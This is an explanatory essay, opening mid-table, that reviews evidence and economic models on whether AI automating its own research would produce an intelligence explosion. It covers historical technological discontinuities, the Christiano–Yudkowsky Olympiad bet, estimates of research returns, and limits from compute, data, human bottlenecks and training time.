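| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
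| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconductivity | 140 |

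The 32% is far too high for technology in general, because the researchers sought out technologies with jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate survey of 50 technologies, which found big jumps in 12, and guesses that about a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard, or 8% of the sample. Even in AI Impacts' data, only about 14% of all progress came from large, robust jumps.

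Several of the ten jumps mattered less than their size suggests. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words and worked for about a month. A ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*, a ship, never filled its holds, and its owners lost money for years. Jumps were also more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well it did its main job. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in the things people care most about, though Grace left open whether more effort makes jumps rarer.

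The flight across the Atlantic fits Yudkowsky's view better. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until one could fly far enough. The record then rose about fourfold at once. AI progress could jump in a similar way if AI improved steadily at every part of AI research but needed people for one essential step until it could do that step too. But Grace thinks that anyone who had followed the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump from the first intercontinental missile. Anyone who tracks the separate skills that AI research requires might also see a takeoff coming.

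AI Impacts looked at two trends in AI, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy at labelling photographs, and found no jump of ten or more years' progress in either. The photograph trend included the 2012 result from AlexNet, the neural network that set off the boom in deep learning. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems, because measuring them in years makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. Explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, so a small advance could count as a jump of centuries, but if performance doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires an improvement of more than a thousandfold. Christiano's own estimate for Go would only just qualify as a ten-year jump.

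The size of a jump also depends on the trend the researchers assume. They calculated a jump of 400 years for the *Great Eastern* by assuming steady growth in the size of ships. When they assumed that growth was accelerating, as it seems to have been, the jump shrank to between 11 and 13 years.

More importantly, a takeoff could be a change in the rate of progress, without any jump. Such changes were fairly common. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Past technologies therefore make a leap from today's AI to superintelligence in a few days look unlikely, but they are much less help in judging whether AI progress could become ten times faster and stay that way.

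### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their probabilities differed, which was whether AI would by 2025 win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. He also put a 4% chance on AI solving the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and gave a rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

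He spelled out his terms shortly before the 2025 contest, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers would have to finish the system before seeing the questions. The system would have 4.5 hours for each day's problems, like the human contestants, and would get no credit for partial solutions.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score that July, and Christiano conceded. OpenAI used an experimental reasoning language model, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Christiano had expected any success to come from a more traditional theorem-proving program in a year with easy problems.

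His other forecast held. Both 2025 systems solved five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest by his rule. In 2024 a DeepMind system solved the sixth problem but not the third, which was the hardest by his rule that year. His forecast was right for those four years, but AI has since gone far beyond school contests, so the result isn't evidence of a lasting limit.

Yudkowsky won, but not by much. He had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. If AI had failed, the same person should have favored Christiano by only about 1.1 to one. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and one commenter who put the chance at 30% did better than either of them.

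The result is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano had written in advance that he knew little about the field, that it had no real trend to extrapolate, and that nobody had invested much in it. His own theory implies that surprises should happen in such fields. Yet he also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That change seems too large, because AI reached gold in steps. DeepMind's system had earned a silver-medal score in 2024, and Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* pointed out just before the 2025 contest that the baseline was already high. Christiano attributed his low forecast for a gold medal partly to having competed in the Olympiad himself, because he thought that people tend to overestimate how hard their own specialty is for a machine.

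World output would be a better test, since Christiano and Yudkowsky expect different things from it. Christiano offered to bet that the economy would grow quickly for several years before any takeoff. It was hard to work out when Yudkowsky could collect, because he would win only once AI was clearly advancing too fast for those years of growth to happen first. By then, if he is right, there would be almost no time left to spend the money.

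## Economic models of AI that improves AI

Yudkowsky's chain reaction depended on a factor, *k*, that he could not measure. Economists who study research use a similar number, which they can try to estimate from records of how much research people did and how much a technology improved.

### Why steady progress takes more researchers

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the capacity of computer chips took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Chips kept improving on schedule only because companies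 spent far more on research.

Economists often describe this with a formula from Charles Jones. If *A* is the level of a technology and *R* is the research going into it, then

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. Below 1, it less than doubles the pace because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, the technology's percentage growth slows unless research keeps increasing.

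For AI software, *A* usually means efficiency. If this year's methods need a third as much compute as last year's to get the same result, *A* has tripled. As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. But if AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Each discovery still leaves fewer easy ideas to find, but it also increases the number of researchers looking for the next one.

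### How r decides whether progress speeds up

The returns to research effort, *r*, measure which of these effects is larger. If efficiency doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research doubles once, then

A = C^r

where *C* is all the research done so far. (In Jones's formula, r = λ/β.) Suppose that AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and twice as many automated researchers do twice as much work. Then research accumulates at a rate proportional to *A*.

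Take r = 1.5. To double *A*, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, so each doubling takes 1.59 times as much research as the one before. But the workforce is now twice as large, so the work takes only 1.59/2, or 79%, as long. At r = 0.8 each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research, and twice the workforce needs 19% longer to do it. In general, each doubling of *A* multiplies the next doubling time by

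2^(1/r − 1)

This is below 1 when *r* is above 1, and above 1 when *r* is below 1. With a first doubling of four months, the formula gives these times:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second | 4.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Third | 5.7 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Tenth | 19 | 4 | 0.5 |
| All ten together | 98 | 40 | 17 |
| Pace afterwards, compared with the start | less than a fifth | the same | ten times |

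Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.5 this takes about 17 months, and progress is then ten times as fast as at the start. If the formula held forever, efficiency would become infinite two months later, so the formula must break down at some point. At r = 0.8 progress gradually slows, but the software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about eight years.

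If *r* is only slightly above 1, the acceleration is much less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests. For the pace of progress to rise tenfold, software efficiency has to rise by a factor of 10^(r/(r−1)), which is about 130 at r = 1.9 but a million at r = 1.2. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much.

### Estimates of r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates of *r* for software. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen once AI could do all AI research. They estimated that *r* was between 1 and 4 by comparing how quickly efficiency had doubled in different areas with how quickly research had grown. The same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden based an estimate on computer vision, which is software that interprets images. Ege Erdil and colleagues had based theirs on chess programs in 2024.

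In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for three areas of AI. They used the number of scientific papers in each area as a stand-in for research effort, and compared its growth with earlier estimates of how quickly the software had become more efficient. For example, if cumulative research doubles every 18 months and efficiency doubles every 12, *r* is 1.5.

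| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |

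Ho and Whitfill's central values all lie between about 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration, but two of their three ranges include values well below 1. The estimate for chess is the only one with a central value below 1. It has the best data, because ratings record how strong programs were each year. But it isn't decisive either, because chess is a narrow field and few companies had a commercial reason to work on it.

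Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use "residual connections", an idea that owes a lot to work on computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind them. But adding every vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant work. The data on results are also crude. Most areas have only an average rate of improvement over many years, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was steady.

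They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes *r* about 0.96. This measure leaves out everything OpenAI learned from other people, which is the opposite fault from that of a worldwide count of papers. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise the estimate of *r*.

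The evidence suggests that *r* is somewhere near 1, with slightly more support for a value above 1 than below. The data can't rule out either fading progress or a very sharp acceleration.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) turned Ho and Whitfill's estimates into a forecast. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaging the three areas gave them λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39 and each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how quickly better software reduces the compute needed for training. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI would be advancing more than ten times as fast as today.

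The 17 months would begin when AI had taken over all AI research, which hasn't happened. By Anthropic's figure, AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level. The forecast also assumes that *r* stays the same while software becomes hundreds of times as efficient, and that neither compute nor data runs short.

The value of λ is a less obvious assumption. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new researcher made all the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio λ/β is still about right, even though the data can't determine either number precisely. But the length of the takeoff also depends on λ itself. If *r* stays at 1.39, the tenfold pace takes about a year and a half to arrive when λ is 1.40, about 23 months when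 it is 1, and about 44 months when it is 0.5.

The starting pace of automated research is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues assume that it matches today's pace and then accelerates. But they also estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least two million top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so if progress were proportional to the number of researchers, it would be hundreds of times faster from the first day.

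Hardly anyone expects that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit, because many experiments have to finish before researchers can plan the next ones. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes. Jones's formula doesn't include this limit. Economists built it for economies whose research grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

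### What fixed compute does to r

In the simple model, doubling the automated researchers doubles the research. That can't be right if they also need chips for their experiments and the number of chips is fixed. Ho and Whitfill work out what would happen under a standard formula in which research depends on both:

research = compute^(2/3) × labor^(1/3)

Doubling the labor alone now multiplies research by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. This divides *r* by three. The central estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Even the top of the range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, barely above 1.

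This adjustment matters more than the differences between the estimates, and there is little evidence for it. The two-thirds figure comes from compute's share of research spending, on the assumption that competition makes companies spend in proportion to what each input contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts compute's share at 59%. Ho and Whitfill's corrections for stock compensation and for staff who don't do research raise it to about 75%. But this share describes a time when skilled people were scarce, so it doesn't show how well researchers would cope if labor became almost free and chips didn't. They might, for instance, design experiments that need much less compute.

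The outcome then depends on whether useful experiments need ever more compute as AI grows. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this from the records of four AI companies, but two versions of its model gave opposite answers. Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their calculation for simplicity, so their 17-month figure describes the case in which compute turns out not to matter.

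### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, objects to a different simplification, counting research in units of labor, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Under such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, which he finds implausible.

His own model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of improvement:

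- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is how much research AI produces from a given amount of compute, on tasks it can already do. Doing such a task better also counts as efficiency.

Neither automating more tasks nor making AI cheaper to run is enough alone. If AI could run experiments almost for free but could never choose which ones to run, progress would soon be limited by how fast people could choose them. If AI could do nearly every task but never became cheaper to run, a fixed stock of chips would support a fixed number of automated researchers, whose progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

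Each kind of improvement has its own version of *r*, and Tadepalli shows that research accelerates by itself only if both are above 1. Using annual growth rates on a logarithmic scale, he calculates them as

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

In both lines, 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year, and 0.92 is the growth rate of software efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year. In the second line, 1.93 is the growth rate of AI's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and 0.458 is the share of that growth that came from better software. The 1.31 describes how research work is spread between short and long tasks. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The 0.39 reflects how poorly an abundance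 of work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others.

The 95% intervals are wide, 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges he considered plausible:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
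| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an intelligence explosion, and it depends on the ranges he chose. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

That finding depends on the capability estimate, which is based on limited data. The figure of 1.31 comes from the 15 tasks in a test suite that took skilled people more than four hours. None of the measured tasks took longer than 18.5 hours, far less than research projects that last for months. The model also assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. If some short tasks stay hard to automate, people will be needed for longer than he calculates.

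The efficiency figure combines four estimates that differ widely. In three of them, efficiency grows between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. In the fourth, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, it grows about 9% a year. They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of that gain came from changes that help more at larger scale, and only a 2.6-fold gain didn't depend on scale. Leaving out the Gundlach estimate would raise Tadepalli's efficiency returns to about 1.26, while using it alone would lower them to 0.1.

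The truth for an explosion with fixed chips probably lies in between. A company with today's chips already works at a large scale, so it could still find improvements that need large scale. But it would lose the extra benefit that past software gained as the number of chips grew, so estimates of *r* that ignore this are too high. Chan and colleagues accept this criticism of the existing estimates, but they also list reasons why the true value might be higher, such as gains made after a model's main training, which most studies leave out.

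Tadepalli counts any *r* above 1 as an explosion, so his 49% includes some very gentle ones. In the simple model, with a first doubling of four months, an *r* of 1.07 would make software 32 times as efficient in about 18 months, compared with 20 months at an *r* of exactly 1. With an *r* of 1.07, progress would become ten times as fast only once software was about two quadrillion times as efficient, and software might well reach physical limits before then. Tadepalli's suggestion that regulators could prevent an explosion by cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% is also less useful than it sounds, because at his central estimate the cut would hardly change the first two years.

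The model doesn't include the need for compute to run experiments, which might slow progress, and it doesn't separately account for AI becoming better than any person at choosing what to study, which might speed progress up.

### Diminishing returns in the chip industry

Thorstad argues against the strong claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is as far above people as people are above mice. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts such growth, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population, based on the accelerating growth of the time, projected that it would reach infinity in 2026, but growth has since slowed and the population is now a little over eight billion.

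Thorstad's central argument is that ideas get harder to find, and he doesn't think AI researchers would escape this. In the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he writes that this growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents". Once the easier ideas have been found, even a better researcher is left with the harder ones.

He is right about that, but progress wouldn't necessarily slow down. His best example is the chip industry, whose research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that time, so each took about 14% more effort than the one before. But when software doubles in efficiency, it supplies 100% more automated researchers, far more than that 14%. The chip figures correspond to an *r* of about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Chip research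 didn't accelerate explosively because people were doing it, and better chips didn't produce more engineers.

The figure of 5 would be much too high for AI software, because chip companies increased their spending on equipment as well as on people. The example shows that research can get steadily harder and still have an *r* well above 1. To rule out an explosion, Thorstad would need evidence that the difficulty more than doubles with each doubling of efficiency, and he doesn't offer any for AI software.

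Thorstad's argument is stronger against the people he is answering. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when nobody had yet found the easy ideas. It can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Estimates of *r* have a milder version of the same problem. They come from little more than a decade of research, and a tenfold pace would require them to hold while software improved hundreds or thousands of times over.

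Bostrom's case for very fast growth used Moore's law. He supposed that AI's capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and inferred that improvement gets easier as a system gets more capable. Thorstad rightly points out that the effort was far from constant. In the chip data, the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. But Bostrom measured difficulty per unit of intelligence, and each doubling adds twice as many units as the last, so the difficulty per unit still fell more than 100,000-fold. That is enough for his equation to produce accelerating growth.

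A second objection to Bostrom's argument is stronger. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but it would be odd to call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and two other tasks. This result depends partly on how performance is measured. In chess and Go ratings, every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. But Thorstad is right that nobody has a unit of intelligence in which Bostrom's equation could be tested. Economists avoid the problem by measuring efficiency instead, but efficiency is a weaker guide to how intelligent the resulting AI would be.

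Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to stop an explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the rest can't, the whole process can run at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli's model gives the same tenfold limit when AI can do 90% of the tasks and no task can make up for another. But the limit rises to a hundredfold when AI can do 99% of the tasks, so the outcome depends on how quickly AI takes over the rest. Even assuming that no task can make up for another, Tadepalli's central figures give capability returns of about 1.35. Thorstad's argument works against an explosion only if some essential task resists automation for a long time.

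His demand for strong evidence still stands, because the estimates of *r* are the kind of evidence he asked for but are too uncertain to meet it. They are also too uncertain to justify his view that the hypothesis's falsity "should be uncontroversial".

### Whether a copy is worth a colleague

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and a co-author reply to sceptics such as Thorstad. They distinguish the strong hypothesis he attacks from a weaker one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also assume by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency and available compute. A commenter on the paper disputes this assumption, arguing that copies of an AI system are identical, whereas two people bring different training and ideas to a problem. In the commenter's view, running five copies of ChatGPT doesn't make the resulting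 idea five times as good.

Davidson's co-author responds by imagining that a top laboratory can copy a researcher called Ava. The copies would work on different problems, and they could retrain and come up with new ideas as engineers already do. Hiring has its own diminishing returns, because a company that has hired the best applicants has to take weaker ones next. The commenter accepts that a few Avas would help roughly in proportion to their number, but thinks a large company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

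Both views are plausible, and the threshold depends on which is right. If doubling the number of copies multiplies useful research by only 2^0.5, a 41% increase, *r* has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. None of the central estimates is that high.

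## Computing power, data, missing ideas and time as limits on speed

Even if every copy of Ava had her own ideas, they would all have to share the company's chips. Chan and colleagues count this among several frictions that could keep automated research from accelerating. The others are diminishing returns (which *r* measures), a shortage of data, tasks that AI can't take over, and work that takes a long time no matter who does it.

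### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

Suppose a company gets ten times as many researchers but no new chips. If the new researchers can design experiments that need less compute and reject weak ideas before testing them, their work makes up for some of the lack of new chips. Economists call labor and compute *substitutes* in this case. If every idea needs its own large experiment, most of the new researchers have to wait for compute, and labor and compute are *complements*.

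The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one can stand in for the other. In the usual formula, with equal weight on each,

research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With the number of chips fixed, extra researchers multiply the amount of research as follows:

| σ | Ten times the researchers | A thousand times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
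| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, adding researchers can increase research output only up to a limit. At 0.5, it can at most double output. An explosion without more chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

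They tried to measure σ from what AI companies buy. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The wage figures come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

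When Whitfill and Wu measured compute as the raw number of calculations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that researchers could readily make up for scarce chips. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its leading models. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are no use without more experiments.

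The two answers differ because chips got cheaper while models got bigger. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but a realistic experiment needs a hundred times as many calculations, the experiment becomes ten times as expensive. Companies bought far more compute per researcher over this period, either because calculations had become cheaper or because the experiments they needed had become more expensive, depending on which price is used.

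The second count seems closer to how AI research works, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had one news report about how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research as on training in every year. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold, although they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

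A better way to settle the question would be to find out how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. But that would raise the limit only once. To keep raising it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. More efficient software wouldn't be enough, because it improves the experiments and the full-sized models in the same proportion.

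Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Scaling laws show that some predictions from very small models already work, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Those figures would help more than another estimate from 27 observations.

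Outside the thought experiment, the stock of chips can grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a second loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more compute and data. This could keep progress accelerating after gains from software alone had stalled, but only as fast as people can build chip factories, data centres and power stations.

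### Internet text after 2028

Developers improved language models largely by training them on more text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The language model Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate. If training sets grew 2.5-fold a year from that size, they would reach the central estimate in a little over two years.

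Chan and colleagues cite the same work when they write that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers also pay experts to demonstrate tasks, but people may have little to teach a system that already outperforms them.

The main way around the shortage is *synthetic data*, training material that AI produces. One form, the computer-scored practice that DeepSeek used for mathematics, needs no new human text. Chan and colleagues think the important question is how widely synthetic data works. They expect it to suit AI research, where AI agents can quickly test a change, and to suit biology much less.

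AI advanced further in mathematics in 2026 than almost anyone expected. In September, it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say mathematicians widely regard the hypothesis as their most important problem. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day.

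De Toffoli and Duede object that this proof doesn't give people insight, as a proof should. Mathematicians have reason to care about that, but it makes little difference to the speed of AI progress. A training method that works is useful to an AI company even if nobody understands why.

Yudkowsky, in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. This is plausible but hasty, because testing a new training method is slower and less conclusive than checking a proof by computer. Producing synthetic data also takes chips, so a company that uses it to overcome the shortage of text may end up shorter of compute.

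### The slowest step

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to any research task that still needs a person. If people have to do 5% of the work, the research can go at most twenty times as fast, and AI has to take over half of the remaining human work to double that limit. An intelligence explosion requires many doublings in a row, so the human share of the work has to keep shrinking.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) studied this question with a model of the whole economy. Software research, chip research and other research each make the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes *explosive*, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these feedback loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

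*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column about the paper, reports a surprisingly low threshold: growth would become explosive once AI did 13% of the tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. A task in chip research counts about ten times as much as one in producing ordinary goods and services, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in chips. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years.

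These figures assume that plenty of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another, so no slow step becomes a bottleneck. Under that assumption, if AI did a million times as much work on 13% of tasks and nothing else changed, output would rise about sixfold. If every task were indispensable, AI could at most free the people who used to do that 13% to help with the rest, which would raise output by about 15%. Real economies lie somewhere in between. The 13% is best read as the share of tasks that would be enough if there were no bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues say plainly that bottlenecks exist and matter. They add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to show anything dramatic.

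Their answer to bottlenecks is speed. If AI takes over new tasks fast enough, growth can still become explosive, because no task stays the slowest step for long. The mathematics supports this, but it leaves open how fast AI will actually take over the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues call this evidence indirect and say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold progress back. (Two of their co-authors, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, also wrote the model, so this isn't an independent endorsement.)

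In the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one step may still have needed a person. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, calls the result amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but argues that AI couldn't have done it alone, because Alpöge guided the work over a period of months. If Marcus is right, an exceptional person still had to choose the direction of the work in November 2026. But Alpöge, working with AI, finished within months what mathematicians had failed to do since 1859. Progress could therefore be large even if it is limited by a step that only people can do.

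### Three-month training runs

Some work is slow even with enough chips and no people involved. The clearest case is training a new model from scratch, which can take three months or more. If this time couldn't be shortened, a company could train at most four successive generations of models a year, however capable its automated researchers were.

The delay would matter little at today's pace but a great deal in an explosion. Chan and colleagues forecast that software efficiency would be doubling about every twelve days when progress was ten times as fast as now. A three-month training run that started then would not benefit from the roughly eight doublings that occurred before it finished.

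Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, treat training time and the computing power needed for experiments as separate obstacles and find possible ways around both. Developers can keep improving a model they have already trained, for example by giving it better tools or more practice at tasks with checkable answers. They can also use more efficient software to shorten the next training run.

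Developers can use a gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run or to train a better model, but the more they use for one, the less they have for the other. Suppose the software doubles in efficiency between runs and they split the gain evenly. Each run then takes 71% as long as the last and still contains 41% more effective training. If the first run lasts 3 months, the next ones last 2.1 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never exceeds about ten months, however many runs there are. So the need to retrain could slow an intelligence explosion considerably without preventing it, as long as efficiency kept doubling between runs.

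Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such processes would slow progress, and that it is unclear how much the workarounds can help. Companies had little reason to find out while a three-month run was short compared with the time people needed to think of improvements. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that leading training runs would stop getting longer by around 2027, but they would still last much longer than a week.

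### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that faster work on present methods would lead to human-level AI. He thinks language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He left Meta to build *world models*, systems that predict how actions will change a physical situation. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and act in the physical world, not from ever-larger language models, according to Jo (2026) in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*.

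Language models learn by predicting the next word. LeCun thinks this works well for code and mathematics, whose sequences are fairly predictable, but poorly for the physical world, where most information is unpredictable. His favourite comparison is that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a job without being trained for it (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026, a Chinese summary of the Seoul talk).

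The comparison is a little unfair because the teenager has spent sixteen years watching things move. But the gap is real, and the mathematical results of 2026 did not narrow it.

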